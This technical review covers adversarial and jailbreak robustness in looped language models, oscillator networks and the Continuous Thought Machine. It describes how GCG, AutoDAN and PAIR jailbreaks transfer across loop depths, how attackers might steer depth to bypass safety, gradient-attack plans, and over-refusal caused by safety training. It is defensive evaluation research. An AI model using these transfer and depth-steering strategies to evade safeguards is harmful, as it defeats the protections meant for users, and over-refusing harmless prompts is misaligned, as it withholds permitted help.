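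$$\bar B_t = \frac{e^{\Delta_t a}-1}{\Delta_t a}\,\Delta_t b \;\approx\; \Delta_t b$$

when $\Delta_t$ is small, so the factor shrinks to zero. They did measure a large effect in practice. After TRADES training, the difference between Mamba's internal signals for clean and altered images grew more than fortyfold across the state-space layers. This explanation doesn't account for it.

They also tested whether attention helps by rescaling the state-space layer's output. They added a small module to DSS that only rescales this output, without looking back at earlier inputs. With TRADES training, DSS's accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 32.6% to 37.6%, about the same as Mega's. Access to earlier inputs may therefore matter less for this kind of robustness than for memory. With PGD training, the module raised accuracy under PGD attacks from 37.3% to 40.7% but lowered it under AutoAttack from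 31.7% to 28.5%.

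## Does safety hold when a looped model runs for more or fewer steps?

Safety does not reliably hold when the number of loops changes. On Ouro-1.4B, one of the main open looped language models, jailbreaks succeeded on 30% of requests when the model ran one loop and on 61% when it ran four. Safety training can lower both rates, but ordinary methods leave large differences between loop counts. A success rate measured at one loop count may therefore be a poor guide to the same model's rate at another.

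### One set of weights, many models

An ordinary Transformer passes its input once through a stack of different layers. A looped model applies one shared block $f$ a total of $r$ times:

$$h_{k+1} = f(h_k, x), \qquad k = 0,\dots,r-1$$

Here $x$ is the input and $h_k$ is the internal state after $k$ loops. An output layer turns the final state $h_r$ into a prediction of the next token. The weights don't fix $r$, so one set of weights gives a family of models, one for each depth. Fewer loops take less compute, so an operator has a reason to run a shallower model than the one its developers tested.

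Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, introduced Ouro, which has 1.4 or 2.6 billion parameters and loops its entire stack of layers. The prompt enters only once, as the starting state. The developers trained the model with four loops and scored its predictions after each one, so it can stop after any of them. A small exit gate estimates a probability $\lambda_t$ of stopping at loop $t$, and the model stops at the first loop $n$ for which

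$$1 - \prod_{j=1}^{n}(1-\lambda_j) \ge q$$

where the operator sets the threshold $q$. If the gate gives 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6 for the first three loops, the left-hand side is 0.2, then 0.6, then 0.84. The model stops after two loops if $q$ is 0.5 and after three if it is 0.8.

*Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) introduced Huginn, the other main example. It has 3.5 billion parameters in eight layers. Two encode the prompt, four form the loop and two produce the output, so 32 loops give an effective depth of 132 layers. The state starts as random noise, and the looped layers receive the encoded prompt again in every loop. The developers drew the number of loops at random during training, with a mean of 32, so that the model would work at many depths.

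### Attack success at each depth

Zhu and colleagues reported that Ouro becomes safer with more loops. They gave it 330 harmful requests at one to eight loops, and GPT-4o rated its responses less harmful as the number of loops increased, even beyond the four used in training. They didn't use jailbreaks, and they limited the base models' answers to 128 tokens.

Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe at One Loop, Risky at Another*, repeated the comparison with jailbreaks. They took harmful requests from AdvBench, HarmBench, JailbreakBench and MaliciousInstruct, and attacked both sizes of Ouro with GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR. All three attacks change only the prompt, unlike backdoors, which an attacker plants in a model's latent reasoning during training. They built each attack separately against the model at one, two, three and four loops, then ran every version at all four loop counts. They used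 HarmBench's classifier to judge the answers. The jailbreak rows in the table below are averages over the three attacks and the four loop counts used to build them.

| Attack success rate | 1 loop | 2 loops | 3 loops | 4 loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B, plain requests | 25.9% | 39.3% | 26.9% | 24.4% |
| Ouro-1.4B, jailbreaks | 29.9% | 48.9% | 61.8% | 61.1% |
| Ouro-2.6B, plain requests | 41.1% | 21.7% | 29.6% | 28.3% |
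| Ouro-2.6B, jailbreaks | 48.1% | 70.2% | 72.9% | 71.5% |

Wang and colleagues describe the attack success rate (ASR) on plain requests as falling as the number of loops increases. Both models have a lower ASR at four loops than at one, but the smaller model's is only 1.4 points lower, and neither model's falls steadily. At two loops, the smaller model's ASR is at its highest and the larger model's is at its lowest. Under jailbreaks, the ASR of both models rises from one loop to three and then levels off.

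*Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, 2026) separately found that changing only the number of loops can change whether a model refuses, without any jailbreak.

Greater safety probably doesn't fully explain the lower jailbreak rate at one loop. Only 59% of Ouro-1.4B's answers to harmful requests passed Azizi and colleagues' filter for repetitive text at one loop, compared with 92% at four. The model also solved 43% of school mathematics problems at one loop and 78% at four. As with some diffusion models, a jailbreak may fail because the model is too weak to give a useful answer. An ASR measured at a low loop count is therefore hard to interpret without the share of broken answers at that count.

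When Wang and colleagues built and ran GCG, a gradient attack, at the same depth, it succeeded on 74% of requests with the smaller model and 82% with the larger. Gradients can vanish or explode in a long loop, but they evidently remain usable through four repetitions. The team tested only Ouro. Huginn's 32 loops would be a harder case, and its random starting state adds noise that an attacker might have to average out.

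### Attacks that transfer between depths

Changing the number of loops helps somewhat against GCG and PAIR attacks but hardly at all against AutoDAN. In the table, the "any of four" rows count a request as broken if at least one of the four versions of the attack worked at the depth being tested.

| Model and where the attack was built | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B, same depth | 74.1% | 49.6% | 61.2% |
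| Ouro-1.4B, another depth | 54.6% | 43.8% | 41.7% |
| Ouro-1.4B, any of four | 90.0% | 74.1% | 74.9% |
| Ouro-2.6B, same depth | 81.8% | 51.6% | 85.7% |
| Ouro-2.6B, another depth | 74.0% | 51.5% | 64.1% |
| Ouro-2.6B, any of four | 94.8% | 81.3% | 97.7% |

Part of the increase in the "any of four" rows comes from having four tries, since four separate attacks built at the same depth would also succeed more often than one. Running those four attacks would show how much the variety of depths adds. The figures are still realistic for an attacker who has the weights and can build as many versions as time allows.

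For a single prompt, the effect of depth can be erratic. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, a GCG prompt built at one loop succeeded against a safety-trained Ouro-2.6B at two and four loops but failed at one and three. Testing only the shallowest and deepest settings can therefore miss a weakness in between.

### SafeBridge

Wang and colleagues first tried ordinary safety training. They fine-tuned the models on example answers, then applied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones. Averaged over all attacks and depths, the attack success rate fell from 50.4% to 21.1% on the smaller model and from 65.7% to 44.9% on the larger.

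Protection varied widely with the number of loops. On the smaller model, jailbreaks succeeded 2.7% of the time at two loops but 35.4% at four. On the larger model, they succeeded 37.6% of the time at four loops but 61.6% at three. Averaging the DPO loss over all four loop depths didn't help. Every depth uses the same weights, so an update meant for one depth changes the others too.

Their remedy, SafeBridge, gives each depth from two to four some parameters of its own. If $u$ is the output of layer $k$ in loop $d$, the model rescales and shifts it:

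$$z = u \odot \left[1 + \tanh(a_{d,k})\right] + b_{d,k}$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the vectors entry by entry, and training sets $a_{d,k}$ and $b_{d,k}$ separately for each loop and layer. SafeBridge also adds a weighted copy of the state after two loops to the state after later ones, because the researchers had seen safer behaviour at that earlier depth. These additions increase the number of parameters by only about 0.02%.

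SafeBridge also changes the training objective. DPO only compares two answers, both of which may be harmful, so SafeBridge adds a safety label for each answer, raising the probability of safe answers and lowering that of unsafe ones. It gives extra weight to the depth that performs worst and penalises the model if an answer's safety score drops from one loop to the next.

SafeBridge reduced the average ASR under attack to 4.6% on the smaller model and 9.9% on the larger. On JailbreakBench with the smaller model, removing the safety labels raised the average most, from 4.4% to 20.8%. Removing the depth-specific parameters raised it to 15.4%.

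#### What it costs

The clearest cost is over-refusal, and it too depends on depth. The table gives the share of XSTest's harmless prompts that the models refused.

| Refusals on XSTest | 1 loop | 2 loops | 3 loops | 4 loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B, original | 14.4% | 7.6% | 9.2% | 10.0% |
| Ouro-1.4B, SafeBridge | 5.6% | 51.6% | 20.8% | 6.0% |
| Ouro-2.6B, original | 12.0% | 10.0% | 11.6% | 11.2% |
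| Ouro-2.6B, SafeBridge | 2.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% | 10.4% |

Most of the increase at two loops comes from the initial fine-tuning, which alone made the smaller model refuse 62.8% of these prompts. Part of the safety at that depth is therefore indiscriminate refusal. SafeBridge copies the state from that depth into later loops, which may spread the indiscriminate refusal to them. On OR-Bench's harder prompts, the smaller model's refusals at three loops rose from 8.2% to 22.8%.

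Another drawback is that developers have to retrain the whole model, since SafeBridge updates all the original weights along with the new parameters. It also doesn't directly train the one-loop setting, which uses the least compute and remains the least safe. With one loop, plain harmful requests still succeeded 15.0% of the time on the smaller model and 16.7% on the larger, compared with at most 1.5% at greater depths.

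General ability didn't drop at four loops. The smaller model's accuracy on school mathematics rose from 78.2% to 80.8%, mostly because of the initial fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues didn't measure general ability at other loop counts.

#### How far to trust the improvement

Wang and colleagues used the same attack prompts for every version of a model, so they never optimised an attack against SafeBridge. Even the "same depth" results for the retrained models therefore come from transfer attacks. Adaptive attacks have often broken other defences, so one designed for SafeBridge could well succeed far more often than 5% to 10% of the time.

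SafeBridge's advantage over ordinary training may also be smaller than it looks. The initial fine-tuning used data that teaches a model to draft an intended answer and check whether it is safe before replying. In one published example, the DPO model outlines a harmful plan, declares it unsafe and refuses, but the classifier still counts the attack as a success. After fine-tuning, the classifier counted plain harmful requests to the larger model as successful 68.8% of the time at four loops, up from 28.3% before, compared with only 43.7% for jailbreaks at the same depth. It would be odd for jailbreaks to work less well than plain requests unless the classifier was often counting such drafts as successes. Some of SafeBridge's improvement may therefore come from the model no longer writing these drafts, although the drafts can themselves leak harmful details.

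Azizi and colleagues propose a simpler remedy. They trained a small add-on to Ouro-1.4B to refuse harmful requests, applying the loss after one randomly chosen loop for each example. When run for one loop, the model refused 58.5% of harmless prompts, compared with 86.5% when the loss was applied only after the last loop and 40.0% for the original model. Accuracy on school mathematics at four loops stayed at 78.3%.

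### A robot controller that fails at every depth

Looped designs are also used in robotics. A vision-language-action model takes a camera image and a written instruction and outputs the movements of a robot arm. *Recurrent-Depth VLA* (2026) introduced RD-VLA, a model of this kind that refines its internal state in a loop before acting, and reported that it performs better with more iterations.

Trinh, Akhtar and Azam (2026), in *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword*, compared it with OpenVLA-OFT, which acts directly, and DeepThinkVLA, which first writes a plan in words. They tested all three on simulated tasks such as putting an object in a basket. The table gives the share of tasks completed under a ten-step PGD attack on the camera image.

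| Model | Parameters | No attack | Random noise | PGD, 4/255 | PGD, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT (acts directly) | 7 billion | 96.5% | 89.0% | 35.2% | 18.2% |
| DeepThinkVLA (writes a plan) | 3 billion | 93.0% | 92.7% | 75.5% | 49.8% |
| RD-VLA (12 loops) | 0.5 billion | 89.2% | 14.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

RD-VLA's 0% task completion under attack is a solid result, because a better attack could not lower it. Testing only with a transfer attack would have missed this weakness. RD-VLA still completed 87.7% of its tasks when given images altered in a single step, also within 4/255, to fool DeepThinkVLA.

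DeepThinkVLA's lead is less certain. At 4/255, ten steps of PGD did no better than a single-step attack, which reduced the model's success to 75.0%, so PGD may have gotten stuck. The single-step attack computed its gradient with the written plan held fixed, and if PGD did the same, it ignored one way the image affects the action. The plan may not explain the model's robustness, since turning it off made no detectable difference under random noise.

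The comparison can't establish that looping causes the fragility, because Trinh and colleagues tested only one model per design and RD-VLA is by far the smallest. The backbone is an unlikely explanation, since RD-VLA and OpenVLA-OFT use the same type of image and language backbone, but size or training could still explain the difference.

#### Does the output collapse to an attractor?

If every loop magnified a disturbance by the same factor, running fewer loops would make the model more robust. Trinh and colleagues tested this by running RD-VLA for 4, 8 and 12 loops. It failed every attacked task at all three depths. They also divided the average change in the robot's action by the size of the attack:

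$$\rho = \frac{\lVert a_{\text{attacked}} - a_{\text{clean}}\rVert}{\varepsilon}$$

The ratio was 48.7, 48.7 and 49.0. If it had grown steadily at the rate they had estimated, it would have doubled between 8 and 12 loops. They conclude that the weakness is structural and lies in the image encoder and the state the loop settles into.

Doubling the attack's limit from 4/255 to 8/255 also barely increased the average change in the action, from 1.51 to 1.54. Trinh and colleagues interpret this as a collapse to a fixed attractor. On their account, once an attack pushes the state far enough, the loop settles somewhere other than its normal answer, so a stronger attack has no further effect.

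This second result weakens the first. If the change in the action has reached a ceiling, $\rho$ depends mainly on its denominator, so $\rho$ is about 49 at 8/255 but would be about 96 at 4/255. A ceiling would also hide any growth from loop to loop. A better test would vary the number of loops under attacks weak enough for some tasks to succeed. Such attacks should exist, since success under random noise fell gradually, from 87.5% at the lowest noise level to 14.8% at the highest.

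The attractor is plausible but unproven, because two attacked actions can be equally far from the normal action and still be quite different from each other. Comparing the final states under the two attack sizes would show whether the loop reaches the same state in both cases.

Attractors can also help a looped model if its input stays intact. In *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026) added random noise to the starting state of eight such models. Huginn and two others that receive the prompt again in every loop kept their usual rates of refusals and broken text, even when the noise was fifty times as large as the state. Ouro, which stores the prompt only in that state, lost the prompt when the noise was four times as large as the state. This stability does not protect against PGD, which changes the image rather than the starting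 state. The same is true of deep equilibrium models.

### Measuring the worst depth

A looped model's robustness varies with its depth, the number of loops it runs. Azizi and colleagues point out that safety evaluations report a single number, measured at full depth. For Ouro-2.6B after DPO, such an evaluation would report an attack success rate of 37.6% under jailbreaks, but the rate is 61.6% with one loop fewer.

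The worst case also depends on who chooses the depth. Let $J_n(d)$ be 1 if the attack on request $n$ succeeds at depth $d$ and 0 if it fails. Then

$$\max_d \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} J_n(d) \;\le\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \max_d J_n(d)$$

The left-hand side is the highest point of the curve and applies when the operator picks one depth for everyone. The right-hand side applies when the attacker can pick a depth for each request. Suppose there are two requests, and one succeeds only at two loops while the other succeeds only at four. The ASR is 50% at each of those depths, but an attacker who can choose the depth succeeds on both requests. The same issue arises with the number of ticks in a synchronising network.

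Anyone who runs open weights can choose the depth directly. With a hosted model, an attacker may be able to influence the depth through the input if an exit gate decides when to stop. The survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) describes inputs that prevent early exits in other kinds of networks and make some language models up to five times slower. Those attacks aim to raise costs, but similar inputs might steer a looped model towards a depth at which a jailbreak works. Ouro's gate can also stop at different depths for different tokens, so one answer may mix several depths. An operator who uses the gate therefore has to test the model with the gate running, because results at fixed depths may not apply.

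## Are networks that compute by synchronisation harder to attack?

One such network seems harder to attack, though less so than its published figures suggest. An image classifier built from Artificial Kuramoto Oscillatory Neurons (AKOrN) can keep more than half its accuracy under attacks that reduce ordinary networks' accuracy to zero, without training on attacked images. But images altered to fool a different network did more damage to the most robust version than the white-box attack did, which is a warning sign of obfuscated gradients. A search of arXiv found no adversarial evaluation of Sakana AI's Continuous Thought Machine (CTM), though one may exist elsewhere.

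### Vectors that pull each other into line

AKOrN takes its name from the Kuramoto model, a description from physics of how oscillators fall into step, as fireflies do when they flash together. Each oscillator $i$ has an angle $\theta_i$ that changes at the rate

$$\dot\theta_i = \omega_i + \sum_j J_{ij}\sin(\theta_j-\theta_i)$$

Here $\omega_i$ is the speed at which the oscillator would turn on its own, and $J_{ij}$ is the strength of its connection to oscillator $j$. A positive connection draws the two towards the same angle, and a negative one draws them towards opposite angles.

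Miyato, Löwe and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Kuramoto Oscillatory Neurons*, turned this model into a neural network. Each unit is a vector $x_i$ with $N$ components and a length of exactly 1, so it can rotate but not grow. One update is

$$\Delta x_i = \Omega_i x_i + \mathrm{Proj}_{x_i}\Big(c_i + \sum_j J_{ij}x_j\Big), \qquad x_i \leftarrow \frac{x_i+\gamma\,\Delta x_i}{\lVert x_i+\gamma\,\Delta x_i\rVert}$$

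The update has four steps:

1. Add up the pulls on the unit. The input $c_i$ comes from the image or the previous block, and the other units pull through the learned connections $J_{ij}$.
2. Remove the part of the total pull that points along $x_i$, leaving only the part that turns it. This is the projection, $\mathrm{Proj}_x(y) = y - \langle y,x\rangle x$.
3. Add the unit's own rotation, $\Omega_i x_i$.
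4. Move the unit by the step size $\gamma$ and rescale it to length 1.

After a fixed number of updates, the network computes lengths of weighted sums of the units:

$$m_k = \Big\lVert \sum_i U_{ki}\,x_i \Big\rVert$$

With the simplest weights, two units that point the same way give a length of 2, two at right angles give 1.41, and two that point in opposite directions give 0. Turning both units by the same angle doesn't change the length, so the readout depends on the angle between them. The network uses these lengths to compute the input $c$ for the next block, and the last block's output gives the classification.

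### AKOrN's results on CIFAR-10

Miyato and colleagues tested networks with three such blocks. The convolutional version makes three updates per block, and each unit interacts only with units nearby in the image. A mixed version uses attention in the last block. The researchers trained both on clean images with ordinary data augmentation, then attacked them with AutoAttack, allowing changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value. They averaged the gradients over the model's random choices (Expectation over Transformation).

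| Network | Trained on attacked images? | Clean accuracy | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | no | 94.41% | 0.00% |
| Vision Transformer | no | 91.44% | 0.00% |
| Repeated convolution, no oscillators | no | 93.46% | 0.00% |
| AKOrN, convolutional, $N=2$ | no | 88.91% | 58.91% |
| AKOrN, mixed, $N=2$ | no | 91.23% | 51.56% |
| AKOrN, mixed, $N=4$ | no | 93.51% | 0.00% |
| Adversarially trained network from 2020 | yes | 85.29% | 57.14% |
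| Adversarially trained network from 2024 | yes | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The network in the third row is the most useful control. It also applies its layers repeatedly and has the same filter sizes, width and learning rate as the convolutional AKOrN, but it has no robustness, so repetition alone doesn't explain AKOrN's robustness. A ResNet trained on noisy images kept 25.5% accuracy under attack, compared with 64.9% for an AKOrN model with about the same clean accuracy.

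Synchronisation alone can't be the explanation, because the units also synchronise when $N$ is 4, and that network has no robustness. In other tasks, $N=4$ works much better. Miyato and colleagues found that AKOrN solved all the standard test Sudoku puzzles with $N=4$, but with $N=2$ it solved almost none and could barely fit the training data. The projection matters just as much. Without it, accuracy under attack fell from 64.9% to 0.1%, while clean accuracy rose from 84.6% to 89.9%.

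#### What could be special about two dimensions?

The update rule suggests an answer that would account for both findings. When $N$ is 2, each unit moves on a circle, and the projection leaves only one number $s$, the strength of the turning force. The unit then turns by the angle

$$\varphi = \arctan(\gamma s)$$

The unit turns by about 6° when $\gamma s$ is 0.1, 84° when it is 10, and 87° when it is 20, so doubling a large force barely changes the angle. The slope of the curve at 10 is about 1% of its slope at zero. Under large forces, each unit therefore behaves almost like a switch, turning nearly 90° in one direction or the other.

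In four dimensions, the turning force also has a direction that can vary continuously, and the unit follows that direction however large the force is. Leaving out the projection has a similar effect in two dimensions, because a strongly pulled unit then points in the direction of the pull.

This explanation is a hypothesis. It depends on the trained networks taking such large steps, which one could check by recording $\gamma s$ on test images. Even if it is correct, the main question remains open. A switch far from its threshold really is insensitive to small changes in the image, but switches also made the gradients of thermometer encoding useless, and that defence had little real robustness.

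### Oscillatory Predictive Learning

*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, September 2026) introduced a more robust version of AKOrN, keeping the two-dimensional convolutional design but changing the training. Its method, Oscillatory Predictive Learning (OPL), first trains the network without labels to predict its internal representation of one altered view of an image from another, then trains it to classify as usual.

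On CIFAR-10, OPL had 86.81% clean accuracy and 76.63% accuracy under attack, with a standard deviation of 0.76 points over five training runs. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, its accuracy under attack was 50.44%. The network starts its units in random positions, so the researchers used AutoAttack's version for random models and averaged each gradient over 20 runs. That version includes only the two forms of PGD and omits FAB and Square Attack.

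The oscillators are essential to this result. A ResNet-50 given the same predictive training had only 0.17% accuracy under attack, whereas AKOrN without that training kept 64.98%. OPL also took about 358 times less computation to train than a leading adversarially trained network, so it would be of practical interest even if its measured robustness were considerably lower.

#### The checks for gradient masking

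Habibi and colleagues ran several checks for gradient masking (also called obfuscated gradients), all with changes of up to 8/255.

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | AKOrN | OPL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.99% | 86.81% |
| AutoAttack for random models | 64.98% | 76.63% |
| PGD, 100 steps | not reported | 76.10% |
| Square Attack (no gradients) | not reported | 81.81% |
| PGD images made on a ResNet-50 | 67.05% | 70.59% |

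Two results are reassuring. Longer PGD attacks did more damage, lowering accuracy from 79.80% after 10 steps to 76.10% after 100, so the gradients contain some useful information. Square Attack was weaker than the white-box attacks, as it should be. However, it may be a weak check here, because it keeps or rejects each change by comparing the model's outputs, and OPL's random starting positions make those comparisons noisy.

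In the last row, images made to fool a ResNet-50, with no access to OPL, reduced OPL's accuracy by 6 points more than the white-box AutoAttack did. The same happened in a separate test that limited the total size of the change instead of the change to each pixel value. AutoAttack must therefore have missed changes that work on at least 6% of the test images. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that the AutoAttack figure isn't a worst case and that stronger adaptive attacks may lower it further.

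By worst result, AKOrN scores 64.98% and OPL 70.59%, so the benefit of predictive training shrinks from 11.7 points to 5.6. OPL's score would fall further if an image counted as safe only when it survived both attacks. It would be about 60% if the two attacks broke entirely different images. A simple next test would be to start PGD from the ResNet's altered images instead of random points, which would combine the strengths of both attacks.

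Randomness doesn't seem to be the source of the robustness, because a version of OPL without random starting positions kept 76.81% accuracy under attack. That version would be easier to test properly, because its gradients need no averaging and an attacker could run all four parts of AutoAttack on it.

The training is less dependable than the standard deviation suggests. In a table of further experiments, two runs with identical listed settings kept 75.85% and 30.13% accuracy under attack. The less robust network had the higher clean accuracy, 89.61% against 87.91%, so choosing by clean accuracy would have favoured it. Either a setting missing from the table differed, or training sometimes produces a much less robust network.

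As with the original AKOrN, robustness nearly vanished with $N=4$. Habibi and colleagues suggest that two-dimensional units are so tightly coupled that an attacker can't change features separately, while four-dimensional units allow it. They haven't tested this explanation. It would mean that the robustness of two-dimensional units is real, but saturation could also mean that the gradients are hidden from the attack.

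### A defence that hides its gradients on purpose

An earlier oscillation-based defence shows how such hidden gradients can look like robustness. In *Adversarial Defense via Neural Oscillation inspired Gradient Masking*, Jiang and Zhang (2022) studied spiking networks, in which a neuron fires a pulse when its internal voltage passes a threshold. They trained the networks with random noise added to that voltage, then kept the weights and replaced the noise with a sine function of the voltage, adjusted so that the neurons fired in nearly the same pattern.

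The two types of neuron therefore give networks with almost the same accuracy, but the sine neuron's gradients are much steeper. Jiang and Zhang argue that this steepness weakens the attack by making optimisation unstable. As evidence, they cite a network that couldn't learn at all when they trained it with sine neurons from the start.

Their tables contain evidence that this robustness is mostly illusory. All figures are accuracy under a five-step PGD attack with a perturbation limit of 8/255.

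| Neuron under attack | Gradients used | VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary spiking | its own | 3.0% | 5.8% | 1.3% |
| Sine | its own | 28.1% | 57.1% | 39.3% |
| Sine | the noisy neuron's | 12.1% | 19.2% | 4.0% |

The last two rows show attacks on the same network that differ only in the gradients used, and the substitute gradients work far better than the true ones. This is a clear case of obfuscated gradients, and the attack with substitute gradients is close to BPDA (Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation). The remaining advantage over ordinary spiking neurons may be real, but five steps of PGD are too few to establish that. Jiang and Zhang did not test gradient-free attacks.

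They also report 71.1% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD and compare it with 47.55% to 55.57% for adversarially trained networks. But the attack in their test used the wrong neuron's gradients, while the other figures come from true white-box attacks.

AKOrN differs in that it learns through the same update rule that the attacker differentiates, so its gradients must be good enough for training. That is only weak evidence that they are good enough for an attack, because training averages over many images, whereas an attacker needs a reliable direction for each one. An attacker could test this directly with BPDA, by running AKOrN's updates unchanged but computing the gradient as if the turning angle grew steadily with the force instead of levelling off. If accuracy under this attack stayed near its published level, the case for real robustness would be much stronger.

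### How the Continuous Thought Machine works

The CTM, which Darlow, Regan and colleagues (2025) introduced, uses synchronisation differently. A conventional convolutional network, the backbone, first converts the image into a set of local features. The CTM never processes the image itself again. Each tick then has four steps:

1. Use attention to choose a weighted mixture $o^t$ of the image features.
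2. Combine this mixture with the current activity $z^t$ of all neurons, giving each neuron $d$ an incoming signal $a_d^t$.
3. Pass the last $M$ incoming signals of each neuron through a small network $g_d$ that belongs to that neuron alone. Its output is the neuron's next activity.
4. Measure how the activity of selected pairs of neurons has moved together so far, and compute the answer and the next attention query from these measurements.

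In symbols, steps 2 and 3 are

$$a^t = f(z^t, o^t), \qquad z_d^{t+1} = g_d(a_d^{t-M+1},\dots,a_d^t)$$

and the synchronisation of neurons $i$ and $j$ and the answer $y^t$ are

$$S_{ij}^t = \frac{\sum_{\tau=1}^{t} e^{-r_{ij}(t-\tau)}\, z_i^\tau z_j^\tau}{\sqrt{\sum_{\tau=1}^{t} e^{-r_{ij}(t-\tau)}}}, \qquad y^t = W_{\text{out}}\, S_{\text{out}}^t$$

Here $S_{\text{out}}^t$ contains the pairs used for the answer, and the learned number $r_{ij}$ sets how quickly a pair's earlier ticks lose weight. Suppose $r_{ij}$ is zero and one neuron's activity over four ticks is 1, −1, 1, −1. Its synchronisation is $4/\sqrt{4} = 2$ with a neuron that has the same activity, −2 with one that has the opposite activity, and 0 with one that stays at 1.

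The CTM produces an answer and a certainty between 0 and 1 at every tick. Certainty is high when most of the probability is on one class. For each image, training averages the lowest loss across all ticks and the loss at the most certain tick. The model can therefore reach its answer early for some images and late for others.

AKOrN's robustness gives little reason to expect the CTM to be robust too. Nothing in the CTM's update rule pushes neurons to synchronise, and the size of their activity can vary, so an attacker could raise $S_{ij}$ by making two neurons more active without changing their timing. Darlow and colleagues ran experiments in eight areas, including image classification, mazes and reinforcement learning, but none tested adversarial robustness.

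### Calibration

A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it rates 80% likely are correct. Darlow and colleagues report very good calibration on ImageNet, where the CTM reaches 72.47% accuracy. On CIFAR-10, they found it better calibrated than a network without recurrence, a conventional recurrent network (an LSTM) and a group of human labellers. They plot the calibration results but give no number summarising them.

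The results apply to probabilities averaged over ticks. Suppose the CTM gives its chosen class 40%, 80% and 99% over three ticks. The average is 73%, well below the last value. On ImageNet, however, Darlow and colleagues found that after about 15 ticks it was best to take the answer from the most certain tick. The model's confidence at that tick may be less well calibrated than the average.

Later experiments show that certainty can rise for reasons unrelated to evidence. In *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve*, Hannagan (2026) let the ImageNet model run normally for four ticks, then froze the neurons' activity while the synchronisation values kept accumulating. The model became more certain than usual, but its final accuracy fell from 73% to 28%. Rescaling the raw scores to a constant overall size removed almost all of the normal rise in certainty, which suggests that much of it comes from the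 scores growing larger rather than from better evidence.

An operator might stop the CTM once its certainty reaches 0.8, for example. An attacker could then look for changes to an image that make the model reach that certainty with a wrong answer, even if the model is well calibrated on ordinary images.

### Stable dynamics that can amplify a disturbance

Hannagan's October 2026 analysis is the closest existing work to a stability test. It examined the official ImageNet model, which has 4,096 neurons and runs for 50 ticks. Hannagan froze the image features, the synchronisation values and the neurons' stored signals at a given tick, so that the tick became a fixed rule for turning one state of the neurons into the next. Applying this rule repeatedly led to a fixed point in 3,055 of 3,072 cases.

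Near a fixed point, a matrix describes how a small disturbance changes from one tick to the next. If the matrix's spectral radius, the size of its largest eigenvalue, is below 1, all sufficiently small disturbances eventually die out. This held in every case, with a median spectral radius of 0.15 and a maximum of 0.95. The matrix's largest singular value gives the most that any such disturbance can grow in a single tick. Its median was 3.2 and its maximum 74.

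A two-dimensional example shows how both can be true:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 10 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

Both eigenvalues are 0.5, so every disturbance eventually vanishes. But a disturbance of $(0, 1)$ becomes $(10, 0.5)$ after one step, about ten times its original size. It then continues as follows:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
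| Size | 1.00 | 10.01 | 10.00 | 7.50 | 5.00 | 3.13 | 1.88 | 1.09 | 0.63 |

A disturbance of $(1, 0)$ halves at every step. Matrices with this kind of temporary growth are strongly non-normal, meaning roughly that their eigenvectors are far from perpendicular. Shrinking along each eigenvector therefore doesn't prevent growth in other directions.

In the CTM, disturbances in random directions shrank to about 0.07 of their size in one tick. A test with random noise would therefore make the model look very stable, but an attacker would look for the few directions in which disturbances grow.

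Temporary growth may also have lasting effects in the CTM, because the answer depends on the whole history of activity. In the ImageNet model, only 3 of the 8,196 pairs used for the answer give noticeably less weight to earlier ticks. In the example above, the disturbance exceeds its initial size for seven steps, and a readout like the CTM's would include all seven.

This doesn't establish that the CTM is easy to attack. Hannagan disturbed the internal state directly, but an attacker who alters an image can affect that state only through the backbone and attention. It is unknown whether small changes to an image can disturb the state in the directions where disturbances grow. Changing the image also moves the fixed point, as in deep equilibrium models, so even a perfectly stable state could give a wrong answer.

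Model size matters too. In a CTM with 128 neurons trained on handwritten digits, no disturbance grew at any fixed point, but in a larger one trained on CIFAR-10, growth was possible at about one fixed point in ten. Testing a small CTM takes less compute but could therefore miss a weakness of the large one.

### A proposed test of the CTM

The following plan is a proposal, not an established protocol. It uses the official ImageNet model and tests limits of 1/255 to 8/255 on the change to each pixel value. The model starts every image from the same learned state and uses fixed pairs of neurons, so the attacker doesn't need to average over random runs.

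#### Gradients through every tick

The attack should differentiate through the whole computation, including the backbone, the attention queries and the accumulated synchronisation values. Treating any of these as fixed would omit one way the image affects the answer. The tester should also record the size of the gradient from each tick, since gradients can shrink or explode over 50 ticks.

#### Two losses

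One attack should target the answer at the final tick and another the answer at the most certain tick. Both should use AutoAttack's scale-free loss, because the CTM's scores grow over time.

The choice of the most certain tick is a discrete step with no gradient. The attacker can replace it with a weighted average over ticks:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t w_t\,\ell^t, \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\beta C^t}}{\sum_s e^{\beta C^s}}$$

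Here $\ell^t$ is the loss at tick $t$, $C^t is the certainty at that tick, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the most certain ticks dominate. An attack that raises this loss pushes the model towards wrong answers and towards certainty at the ticks where it is wrong. The tester should still count successes with the real rule.

#### A control attack on the backbone

The CTM depends on an ordinary convolutional network for everything it learns about the image, and that network may be its weakest part. Hannagan found that giving the model another image's attention queries at every tick lowered its accuracy by only 7%, which suggests that much of what distinguishes one image from another is already in the backbone's features. The control attack ignores the ticks and changes those features as much as possible:

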